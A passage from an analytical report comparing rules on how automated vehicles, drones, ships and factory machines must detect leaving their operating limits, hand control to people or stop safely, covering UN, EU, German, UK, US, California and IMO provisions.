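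Extra staff help only if they are already at their desks. Otherwise the company has to reduce the number of vehicles before the storm, while it can still do so in an orderly way.

The formula also covers only helping, which starts with a request from the car. A remote operator who has to notice that a van has failed to detect the ice must watch its video all the time, but with 20 vans he can give each only three seconds a minute. By Bainbridge's argument, he wouldn't keep up even that for a whole shift. A maker therefore can't count a remote operator with 20 vans as a safeguard against an ODD exit that the vans' own monitors miss.

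### Dividing the work by the time available

Whether a human operator can take on part of the duty depends mostly on how much time the operator has to respond. The maker should judge whether that time is enough by how long slow operators take, not average ones.

| Decision | Time available | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to send the vans out, given tonight's forecast | Hours | A person |
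| Which roads to avoid after a flood warning | Minutes to hours | A person |
| Taking over before the motorway ends | 100 s from 2 km away | A person, if warned early |
| Finding a way round a fallen tree, once stopped | Minutes | A remote operator |
| Braking for a sudden bank of fog | 1 or 2 s | The machine |
| Recognising that glare has blinded a camera | Under 1 s | The machine |

The end of the motorway shows how to check such an entry. The slowest reader in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have covered 420 metres at the van's speed before taking over. If she then needed 40 seconds to steady her driving, as in the study by Merat and colleagues, she would cover another 800 metres. Adding figures from two experiments gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a warning 1.2 kilometres ahead might be enough even for her and that one 200 metres ahead would not be. The minimum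 warning times set by regulators don't always allow this much distance.

Human operators can help most before a trip begins. If the forecast is for rain followed by freezing temperatures, a fleet manager can set a van that afternoon to drive all night as if the roads were icy. A drone pilot who sees that a front will bring gusts above the drone's limit at three o'clock can leave it on the ground. Once the drone is in the air, a gust will reach it before he can move the stick.

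Flight 447 is another example. The crew turned slightly to avoid the storms ahead, while several other crews in the area that night made larger detours. The Flight 447 crew had minutes to discuss how far to go round, a decision that called for the sort of judgement pilots have, but only seconds to decide what to do after the autopilot disconnected.

A person who makes the decision beforehand needs the authority to enforce it. If the fleet manager has to justify every cancelled delivery to the sales department, she will tend to send the vans out in doubtful weather and trust their monitors to catch anything serious. But the engineers may have accepted a weaker monitor because they trusted her not to send the vans out in such weather. Each side then relies on a safeguard that the other has weakened. A written rule, such as no trips when the forecast gives more than a 20% chance of ice, makes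 this less likely, provided someone checks that people follow it.

The machine has to keep the decisions that must be made within seconds, and those that depend on information only it has, such as the state of its cameras or a disagreement between its sensors. It must also check that the person is ready to take over. Before the van gives up control to the driver with the book, it needs some sign that she has understood, such as a deliberate steering movement while her eyes are on the road. Until it gets that sign, it has to keep driving as well as it can. The test-track crashes suggest that even a sign like this doesn't prove she has understood.

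Sooner or later, a van will need help while its driver is asleep or its remote operator is busy with another van. It then has to slow down, find a place and stop by itself. A maker who adds a human to the system therefore still has to build and test the automatic fallback.

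## What do the rules for automated vehicles require?

Most of the rules lawmakers have made so far require an automated driving system (ADS) to recognise the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) and then hand over to a person or stop. Few specify how reliably it must recognise that edge, or how many seconds' warning the person must get.

### Two UN texts adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two texts on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises the forum's working papers, lists them as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. The global regulation took about ten years to finalise, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

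The forum wrote two texts because countries check vehicles in different ways. In Europe and Japan, an authority examines a new type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, and other members of a 1958 agreement recognise that approval. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the United States is not part of that agreement. It belongs to a 1998 agreement that produces global technical regulations for each country to write into its own law.

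Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, around late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, which doesn't fit this timetable. The regulation will bind every member of the 1958 agreement except those that object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it.

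Regulation 185 won't by itself allow a driverless van onto a public road, because governments still issue their own national approvals, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out. The global regulation requires even less of governments. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explained that each member of the 1998 agreement should start a process to adopt some or all of it. A country that finds it can't do so must explain why to the forum in writing. An American carmaker therefore has no duty under the global regulation unless the US government adopts it.

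China has written its own, more detailed version. Its representative told a UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft global text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China published the resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. It applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the human in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes while doing so, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A car that can do this might reach the hard shoulder rather than stopping in a middle lane like some of the robotaxis in Wuhan.

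### What the UN texts ask of a maker

*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) sets out the main duties. Within its ODD, an ADS must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. It must respond properly in normal traffic, in critical situations and when something fails, and it must reduce the risks from its own limitations. The maker must have a safety management system (company procedures for finding and controlling risks) and keep monitoring its vehicles after they go on sale. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

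The maker shows all this in a safety case. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from the road than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

To apply for approval, the van's maker would declare the limit of 10 millimetres of rain an hour, explain how the van recognises heavier rain and what it does next, and supply evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An authority would examine the argument and could run its own tests. The European Commission has proposed guidance that would allow these tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, according to a list of spring papers on GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Under that guidance, an inspector could spray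 the van with 25 millimetres of simulated rain an hour to see whether it stops.

This approach suits unforeseen conditions better than a fixed test would, since makers could tune a van to pass a known rain test without learning how it handles a washed-out bridge. Its weakness is that authorities may accept different evidence. One might accept a van that detects 95% of storms, while another might want 99%. In September, the UK also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa.

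Someone also has to decide which surprises a competent driver would handle. In May, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, but some experts asked whether the change would require an ADS to respond to insects, and the decision was postponed.

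### Stopping, warning and reporting under the UN texts

In the UN texts, an ODD applies to a single feature of a system, not to the whole vehicle. A car might have one feature for motorways and another for city streets, so taking a slip road could move it from the first feature's ODD into the second's. The texts also distinguish features that rely on a fallback user, a person who takes over when asked, from features that don't.

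If no person takes over, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, the 2026 texts' name for a minimal risk condition. A British paper from September lists events that can lead to one, including ODD exits, collisions, faults, a remote operator's order to stop, and failed handovers. It also lists unanswered questions, such as whether the feature should switch off once the vehicle has reached that condition and what it should record after an ODD exit. For example, it is undecided whether a van that has stopped for fog may set off again by itself when the fog lifts.

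The rules and proposed guidance don't specify a single place where the vehicle should stop. The rules set out when a vehicle needs a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposed guidance. Under that guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. SAE International wanted the guidance to state more clearly that a vehicle must aim for a safe location after an ODD exit, whether or not it has a fallback user, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

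A maker must report when an ADS needs to reach a mitigated risk condition and fails. SAE noted in April that the rules don't require a report when the vehicle reaches one in an unsafe place, partly because nobody has defined an unsafe place to stop. They also don't require one for conflicts with other traffic on the way there (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises SAE's paper). If a van stops for fog in the middle lane of a motorway, its maker may therefore have no failed stop to report. Brettin and colleagues cite an argument that a minimal risk condition isn't a safe state if its risk is above what people accept. The reporting rule would be more useful if it made the same distinction.

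The handover to a person has gaps too. Regulation 185 calls the process a deactivation procedure, but it does not clearly define when a procedure started by the system begins, according to a change request from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. A warning time means little if nobody knows when to start the clock. The same group submitted a series of proposals for October's meeting:

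- An early notice telling the user to prepare would not start the procedure.
- The vehicle would switch off any films or other activities it had allowed, as soon as the procedure starts.
- The ADS would reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and could take control back if the driving became unsafe.
- If the user isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out, or if there was never enough time for a handover, the vehicle would go to a mitigated risk condition.

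The group also wants a stricter check that the user is ready. She would have to be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover, as well as be looking at the relevant parts of the scene. This would improve on checking her eyes alone, which would not have caught the drivers who hit the obstacle in the test-track experiment.

Monitoring after release is supposed to reveal what the safety case missed. The European Commission told the October meeting about research on possible indicators, which used American records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The time left before a collision scored 0.832. Such measures should help find vans that follow too closely, but they would not find the van on an icy, empty road, because there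 is no vehicle ahead of it.

Governments have left two subjects that matter for ODD exits to a later phase of work. The first is a common vocabulary for describing an ODD, and the second is remote assistance, including what an ADS should do when expected help doesn't come. Remote assistance looks fairly urgent after the San Francisco power cut, which left a queue of robotaxis waiting for confirmation. The official guidance, which will explain the rules without adding new duties, is also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date it could be adopted.

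### Ten seconds on the motorway

UN Regulation 157, an older rule that the same forum adopted in 2020, is much more specific about the handover. It covers Level 3 automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes.

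The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to hand control back, and the maker must declare the types of situation in advance. The regulation defines a planned event as one that is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway. The system must issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request, early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. An unplanned event can't be known in advance but is very likely to happen at some point, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects such an event.

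The warning has to become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began, unless there is a severe failure. During the manoeuvre it should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking to a stop. If it holds that speed until the manoeuvre starts, it therefore has to warn the driver at least 524 metres before a planned event.

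Ten seconds is enough for most, but not all, of the drivers in the simulator studies described earlier. The slowest reader in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took about 21 seconds. Her car would begin braking after ten seconds and stop nine seconds later, so it would already be stationary on a motorway when she took the wheel. Stopping would be safer than leaving her to drive into the event, but it could put the drivers behind at risk.

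When a car enters a bank of fog, the ten seconds that protect the driver from a sudden handover begin only once the system detects the fog, and the car is still moving. The regulation separately requires the system to adapt its speed to the weather, and requires the maker to give it ways to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the range of its sensors. So the car shouldn't continue at 130 km/h with 40 metres of visibility while it waits for the driver to take over.

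The washed-out bridge fits neither category, since nobody knew about it and few people would call it very likely. Another clause gives the driver some protection by requiring the system not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, but that protection still depends on what a maker should have foreseen.

### The European Union's duty to anticipate an exit

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, including driverless shuttles and vans. Its technical annex comes closer than the other rules here to explicitly requiring detection of an ODD exit. The ADS must recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD, determine whether they allow it to switch on, and respond when one is no longer met. It must also be able to anticipate exits. The manufacturer sets measurable limits for conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light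 and road markings.

When the vehicle reaches a boundary, it has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn its on-board or remote operator, if it has one. It should brake gently where it can and stop in the safest place the traffic and road allow. It may leave only after the automated driving system or an operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

The van in the storm would fall under these duties. If its maker left out a visibility sensor, the van couldn't recognise one of its declared limits, and an authority would have good grounds to refuse approval. Black ice is a harder case because the duty to recognise boundaries covers only those the maker has set. If the maker forgets to set one for grip, the van has no such boundary to recognise, and the authority has to notice the omission when it examines the safety argument.

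*Automated vehicles* (2026), which compares European, Swiss and German rules, describes an automated driving system as one that recognises the limits of its operational design domain and its own malfunctions, and controls all reasonably foreseeable traffic scenarios. The word "reasonably" spares manufacturers from having to anticipate every scenario, but it also weakens the clearest detection duty in Europe when a vehicle meets something nobody anticipated.

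The EU's March 2026 amendment to the regulation, published on EUR-Lex, adds separate technical specifications for automated valet parking. EU countries still decide where fully automated vehicles may operate in traffic and how they may do so, so a van with European approval may need further permission to operate in a particular town.

### Germany divides the work between people

Germany's Road Traffic Act gives more detail about the people involved. Sections 1a to 1c, added in 2017, cover vehicles with a driver who may hand over the driving to the vehicle. Sections 1d to 1l, added in 2021, cover driverless vehicles in areas that the authorities have approved.

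A vehicle of the earlier kind must be able to detect that the driver needs to take over and warn her early enough to do so, though the Act doesn't specify a number of seconds. She may turn her attention away from the road, but she must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the vehicle signals her to, or when she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

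The duty to detect an ODD exit therefore falls partly on her. Suppose she looks up from her book and sees thick fog, but the van has given no warning. She can't go back to reading just because there was no warning. But since the law allows her to read, it can hardly require her to notice everything an attentive driver would. Presumably "obvious" covers things a person would notice while reading, such as a hard jolt or other drivers sounding their horns.

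The law requires a driverless vehicle to recognise its own limits. If it reaches one, has a fault that affects the driving, comes to the edge of its approved area or loses its radio connection, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition by stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on.

A human technical supervisor can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, such as crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly, but must act when it sends a signal and contact the passengers when it has stopped. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor approves it. The vehicle's keeper, normally the company running it, must maintain it and make sure that somebody does the supervisor's job. The maker must assess the risks, show that the vehicle meets the legal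 requirements, and train the people who will work with it.

This division of the work seems sensible, since one person can't closely monitor a whole fleet. It also means that if the van doesn't recognise the ice, the supervisor gets no signal. Unless she knew about the ice from another source, the failure lies with the vehicle and the people who designed, approved or dispatched it.

### Britain's authorised entity

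The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how an automated vehicle drives. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene. The authorities approve a self-driving feature for particular locations and circumstances, and the company must then make sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The government must write a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

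Some features will need a user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who can take over. When she needs to do so, the vehicle issues a transition demand, and she has a set transition period to respond. The Act requires that she can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take control. During that period, the vehicle must keep driving safely and legally, and if she doesn't respond, it must deal with the situation safely. The Act leaves the length of the period to be set when each feature is approved. Vehicles without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator to oversee their journeys.

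While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge generally can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives, but this protection ends with the transition period. If the vehicle signals her to take over because of fog and she ignores it, she may be answerable like any other driver after that period, even though the vehicle should still attempt to stop.

If the vehicle never detects the fog, it issues no demand, so the period never starts and the driver keeps her protection. This is better than telling a driver she is always responsible, because the company that built the detector bears the consequences when it fails. But it also gives the company a reason to issue demands early and often, so a regulator would need to watch for features that issue them unnecessarily.

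Most of this is not yet in effect. When Gardner wrote in July 2026, the government still had to produce regulations and guidance on approval, operator licensing and monitoring in use. In 2025 it said it aimed to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027. Gardner expects the UN standards to shape the technical requirements and the Act to supply the British rules on authorisation and enforcement.

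### The United States acts afterwards

No US federal rule requires an automated vehicle to detect that it has left its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and airbags. They can sell a vehicle that meets these standards without first getting the government's permission.

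NHTSA's main power is to order a maker to notify owners of any defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety and fix it free of charge. Makers usually start recalls themselves, often after NHTSA has begun asking questions. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days. A defect can be in the software, even when the vehicle works exactly as its designers intended. Waymo's flood recall, for example, concerned how its cars respond to water they have detected.

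NHTSA can in effect impose a duty to detect or respond retroactively, by treating a system's failure to do so as a defect. The Tesla inquiry may show how far this goes for driver assistance. This approach can address dangers that rule-writers did not foresee, and it doesn't delay new designs. But it usually depends on someone noticing a problem on the road, often because of a crash. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems, but this requirement doesn't cover an ODD exit without a crash.

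NHTSA began work on new guidance in 2026. It opened a public docket on 31 July to collect comments for a year, and plans to publish draft chapters as the work proceeds. Possible subjects include roadworks, remote assistance, safety cases, the abilities a system needs, and continuous monitoring after release. The guidance will be voluntary, so it won't create a federal duty to detect when a vehicle has exceeded its limits of safe operation. It could still matter in a defect case or a lawsuit, where a company might have to explain why it ignored advice that its competitors followed.

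### California and the freeway order

California fills part of the gap through permits, which companies need from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy automated vehicles on the state's roads. Under deployment rules that date from 2018, a company must state the vehicle's ODD and certify that the vehicle can't operate in autonomous mode outside it. The company must also identify common conditions that the vehicle can't handle reliably. The rules give snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones as examples. The company must then describe what the vehicle will do if it meets such a condition or is outside its ODD, such as warning a driver, moving out of traffic or reaching a minimal risk condition.

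Because the rules mention black ice, the van's maker couldn't easily say it hadn't considered the hazard. It would have to either claim that the van copes with ice or explain how the van recognises ice and stops. However, a certificate that the van "can't" operate outside its ODD is a strong promise. A map can enforce limits on road type or a city boundary, but enforcing limits on rain, fog and ice depends on how well the van's monitor detects them.

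A state law passed in 2024, AB 1777, lets emergency officials limit where automated vehicles can go. Since July 2026, they have been able to send a company a message marking off an area, such as a flooded street or the site of a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid the area. The vehicles handle a boundary on a map much better than they handle floodwater, but someone at the scene still has to recognise the danger and send the message.

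The DMV can suspend a permit if it finds that vehicles pose an unreasonable risk. It suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. One of its stated reasons was that Cruise had given misleading information about the safety of its technology. The suspension stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars in the state, whatever the road or the weather.

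On 11 November 2026, the DMV took the narrower step of restricting Waymo's cars from California's freeways because of how they handled construction zones. The spring pause in freeway driving and the roadworks recall had not fixed the problem. The order let Waymo's city service continue.

With this restriction, the DMV in effect redrew Waymo's ODD. Freeway roadworks are difficult for an automated car to detect because lane lines disappear, cones move overnight and the map may be out of date. The boundary of a freeway is easier to detect because it is mapped and fixed. By closing the whole freeway to Waymo, the DMV removed the need for its cars to detect roadworks there. However, Waymo also can't use the stretches of freeway without roadworks, and its passengers have to take slower routes, where they may meet roadworks on ordinary streets.

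Until a company can show that its cars reliably recognise construction zones, keeping them off freeways entirely is probably safer than barring them only from stretches with scheduled roadworks. The cars can always detect whether they are on a freeway. The narrower limit would depend on complete and current information about every site, and a car could still fail to recognise an unannounced lane closure.

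### Who must detect, and what must follow

Some of the rules in the table are not yet in force, and several of them apply only to certain kinds of vehicle.

| Rule | Who must detect | What triggers the duty | Response due | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | The ADS | ODD exit, fault, collision or failed handover | Handover to a fallback user, or a mitigated risk condition | Start of the procedure not clearly defined |
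| UN Regulation 157 | The lane-keeping system | Planned event, unplanned event or failure | Transition demand, then a minimal risk manoeuvre | At least 10 s before the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure |
| EU 2022/1426 | The ADS | An ODD condition no longer holds, or an exit is approaching | Minimal risk manoeuvre and a warning to any operator | No number of seconds |
| Germany, with a driver | The vehicle, and the driver if it is obvious | Need for manual control | Driver takes over without delay | "Sufficient" reserve of time |
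| Germany, driverless | The vehicle | System limit, fault, lost connection or edge of the approved area | Stop in the safest possible place | Enough time for the supervisor to act, where her help is needed |
| UK Act of 2024 | The vehicle, for which the authorised entity answers | Need for the user-in-charge to take control | Transition demand, then a safe response by the vehicle | Long enough to prepare and take over |
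| US federal law | Nobody, by any specific rule | A safety defect | Report and recall | None for drivers |
| California | The vehicle, as the permit holder certifies | ODD exit or a disclosed condition | The response described in the application | No number of seconds |

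## What do the rules for drones, ships, factory machines and weapons require?

Most rules for automated vehicles require the vehicle to detect when it has reached its limits. For other machines, lawmakers often give that job to a pilot, a remote operator or a company's staff. The table shows who must notice, what counts as a limit and what must happen next.

| Rules | Who must notice | What counts as the limit | What must follow |
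|---|---|---|---|
| US drones, Part 107 | The pilot | Visibility, distance from cloud, sight of the drone | Stay on the ground or end the flight |
| US drones, proposed Part 108 | The operating company, with help from automation | Approved area and height, and the aircraft's own limits | The company's staff or the drone's software responds |
| EU drones, specific category | The operator and its pilot | The authorisation's conditions and a set volume of airspace | Contingency procedure, then emergency procedure |
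| Ships, IMO code | The ship's systems and its operators | The ship's operational envelope | Fallback state, then contingency plan |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The machine, which alerts a supervisor | Its task and movement space, and any dangerous or unforeseen situation | Supervisor stops it or moves it to safety |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The staff of whoever uses the system | The provider's stated limits, or a risk to people | Stop the system, suspend its use and report |
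| US Directive 3000.09 | The weapon | The time, area and other constraints on the engagement | End the engagement or ask the operator |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | The people responsible for the attack | The target isn't military, or civilian harm would be excessive | Cancel or suspend the attack |

Some of these rules were not yet binding in early December 2026. Part 108 was still a proposal, the ship code was voluntary, and the EU's new machinery rules and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply.

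### Drones within the pilot's sight

Part 107 of the US aviation rules has covered commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) since 2016. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Part 107 requires a pilot or a network of observers to keep the drone in sight throughout the flight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver.

Before take-off, the pilot must assess the local weather and the people and property nearby. Visibility must be at least 3 miles from the control station, and the drone must stay at least 500 feet below any cloud and 2,000 feet horizontally from it. The pilot must also end the flight if she knows, or has reason to know, that the drone is no longer in a safe condition, so a pilot who ignores a battery warning can't claim she didn't know.

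Part 107 sets no limit on wind. Suppose the maker allows steady wind of up to 10 m/s, and the pilot measures 6 m/s with a handheld gauge 2 metres above the ground. By a common rule of thumb, wind speed grows with the seventh root of height, so at 100 metres it would be about 10.5 m/s (6 × 50^(1/7)), which is over the drone's limit. The drone's software could estimate the wind from how far the drone has to tilt to hold its position, but Part 107 doesn't require this. The pilot has only a general duty not to fly carelessly, and she is less able than the drone to measure the wind.

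### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

The FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025 to allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would replace what DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a patchwork of waivers and exemptions. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal, until 7 December 2026, to issue a final rule. The White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final rule since 10 July and had not finished four days before the deadline, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

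AirData's *Part 108* explains that Part 107 is for individual pilots, while the proposed Part 108 would be for organisations and would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds. A company would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee its flights and flight coordinators to monitor them. Neither would need an FAA pilot's licence, because the aircraft would mostly fly itself. The maker would have to declare that the aircraft met accepted technical standards.

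Under the proposed US rule for flying drones beyond the operator's sight, flights would stay at or below 400 feet, within boundaries approved by the FAA, and start from preselected sites with controlled access (Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*). A drone can check its height and position against such limits fairly easily. Weather is harder to check when nobody is near the drone to watch the sky, so the company has to rely on forecasts, ground stations and any sensors the drone carries.

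The proposal would also require pilots of aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. But an aeroplane flying at 50 m/s and a drone flying towards it at 20 m/s would close a kilometre in about 14 seconds, and the pilot might not see a drone two metres across until it was much closer. In January 2026, the FAA reopened its public consultation on this part of the proposal. Ryan adds that a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

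### Europe's risk assessment for drones

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2019/947 sorts drone flights by risk. In the open category, which covers low-risk flights within the pilot's sight and up to 120 metres high, the pilot must break off a flight that endangers people, property or other aircraft. Most flights beyond the pilot's sight belong in the specific category, where the operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. Before take-off, the pilot must check that conditions are within the limits in that authorisation. For autonomous flights, in which the pilot can't intervene, the operator's procedures must assign the pilot's tasks for every phase.

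Operators generally use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. The operator first gives the flight a ground risk class, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. In version 2.5, a drone up to a metre across, flying at up to 25 m/s over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, starts in class 5. A parachute can lower that to class 4 if the operator has good enough evidence that it works.

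The operator then rates the risk of meeting other aircraft and combines the two ratings into a level from I to VI. In airspace with little traffic, the suburban drone would be at level IV without the parachute and level III with it. Higher levels require stronger evidence for areas such as training, maintenance and design. One of SORA's objectives is for the operator to define measurable weather limits and keep to them, much as ISO expects for an automated vehicle's ODD.

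SORA also limits where the drone may fly. The operator marks out the airspace where the drone will normally fly and surrounds it with a contingency zone. If the drone enters this zone, a contingency procedure should bring it back or land it. If it flies beyond the contingency zone, the operation counts as out of control, even if the drone is flying properly, and the operator must start emergency procedures.

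The width of the contingency zone depends on how quickly the drone or pilot notices the problem. Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s, its measured position may be off by 3 metres, it takes a second to react, and it brakes at 3 m/s². It needs 3 metres for the position error, 15 to react and 37.5 to brake, or about 56 metres in total. With a 10 m/s tailwind, it crosses the ground at 25 m/s and needs about 132 metres. An operator who fails to notice the wind could therefore lose control of the operation while believing that the zone was wide enough.

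### A ship's operational envelope

The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first code for autonomous ships on 21 May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July for large cargo ships that trade internationally and covers autonomous and remotely operated functions. It will remain voluntary for at least two years while governments test it, with the aim of making it mandatory later, according to Sea and Job's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous ships*.

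Under the adopted text, annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), each autonomous system has an ODD, and the whole ship has an operational envelope that describes what it can and can't do. The envelope includes the area of operation, traffic, weather, radio coverage and the division of work between people and machines. Each system should be able to detect whether its current state meets its ODD. The crew and remote operators should get an alert when a critical system has exceeded its ODD or is about to.

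The code uses the term "ODD" more broadly than SAE International does. The code's definition includes component failures, so a broken radar can take a ship's system outside its ODD.

Suppose a ship's camera-based lookout is designed for clear air, and fog forms. The lookout system is outside its ODD, but the ship as a whole is still inside its envelope because it can navigate by radar at a lower speed. The code calls this a degraded state. If the radar then fails, the ship may no longer be able to stay inside its envelope, and it should enter a fallback state, such as holding its position or anchoring. If it can't do so, it is in an unsafe state, and people should get another alert and follow a contingency plan.

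Designers have to choose a ship's fallback states in advance and show that these stop a situation from getting worse. A fallback state should not itself create an intolerable risk, and some ships may need more than one independent fallback. These conditions are stricter than an instruction to stop. For example, an anchor is useless in 3,000 metres of water, so a ship that crosses oceans needs another fallback. It may have time to use it, since a ship that loses its engine 12 nautical miles from shore and drifts towards land at 1.5 knots has eight hours before it runs aground.

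Fallback states cover failures and conditions that the designers identified, but other parts of the code may help with those they didn't. A stability system should measure the ship's motion continuously and raise an alert when the motion exceeds set thresholds. It can therefore detect heavy rolling caused by an unusual wave pattern, even if nobody listed that pattern. It should also be able to suggest a change of speed or course.

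### The master stays responsible

A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, however much of the work its systems do. The master may be ashore in a remote operations centre, but has to be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at any moment. Each needs time to understand the situation before taking over.

The code also expects crew and remote operators to be "always" able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. Friedman (2026), analysing a late draft in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that this seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous function as one that works without human intervention. She doubts that a completely autonomous function could exist in practice under the code.

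The two ideas are compatible if a system can work alone while somebody stands ready. A harder problem, which Bainbridge described, is that people who rarely need to act become bad at it. IMO calls for "ample time and sufficient information" before a person takes over but doesn't specify how many minutes. Time and information should be easy to provide when a storm builds over an afternoon. But two ships six nautical miles apart, approaching each other at 15 knots each, will meet in 12 minutes, and a remote operator new to the situation would need some of that time to understand it.

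Staffing can make this worse. For example, the code says that if a centre is approved to control one ship and the company adds a second, the authorities may need to review their assumptions. Such a review is a useful precaution against the sort of backlog Waymo's remote staff faced in the San Francisco power cut.

### Machines in factories and warehouses

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its safety requirements bind manufacturers, while separate workplace laws cover employers. Under the regulation, a control system must not create a hazard when a part fails, its logic contains an error or somebody makes a foreseeable mistake.

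If a machine's behaviour can evolve as it learns, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions through a risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its users may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard. For example, a warehouse robot that has crossed an oily patch a hundred times without slipping can't use that record to raise its own speed limit there if a higher speed could hurt someone.

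The regulation also covers mobile machines that work without an operator's constant attention, such as driverless forklifts. The manufacturer can confine such a machine to an enclosed area, fit it with devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both. If the machine needs a supervisor, it must send that person complete and accurate information about its operation. The supervisor, who may be elsewhere, can stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active.

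The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention. No manufacturer can guarantee that a machine will detect every such situation, so a more practical reading is that it should check for general signs of trouble, such as a blocked route, unexpected wheel slip or two sensors that disagree.

The duty is easier to meet on a factory floor than on a road. A forklift moving at 1.5 m/s that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s² stops within 1.2 metres. It can usually stop safely whenever its monitor raises an alarm, then wait for the supervisor. Exceptions, such as stopping in front of a fire exit or while carrying molten metal, need planning.

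### The EU AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, and five of its articles bear on limits:

- Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life.
- Article 13 requires the provider to tell users how accurate the system is and which known or foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate or dangerous.
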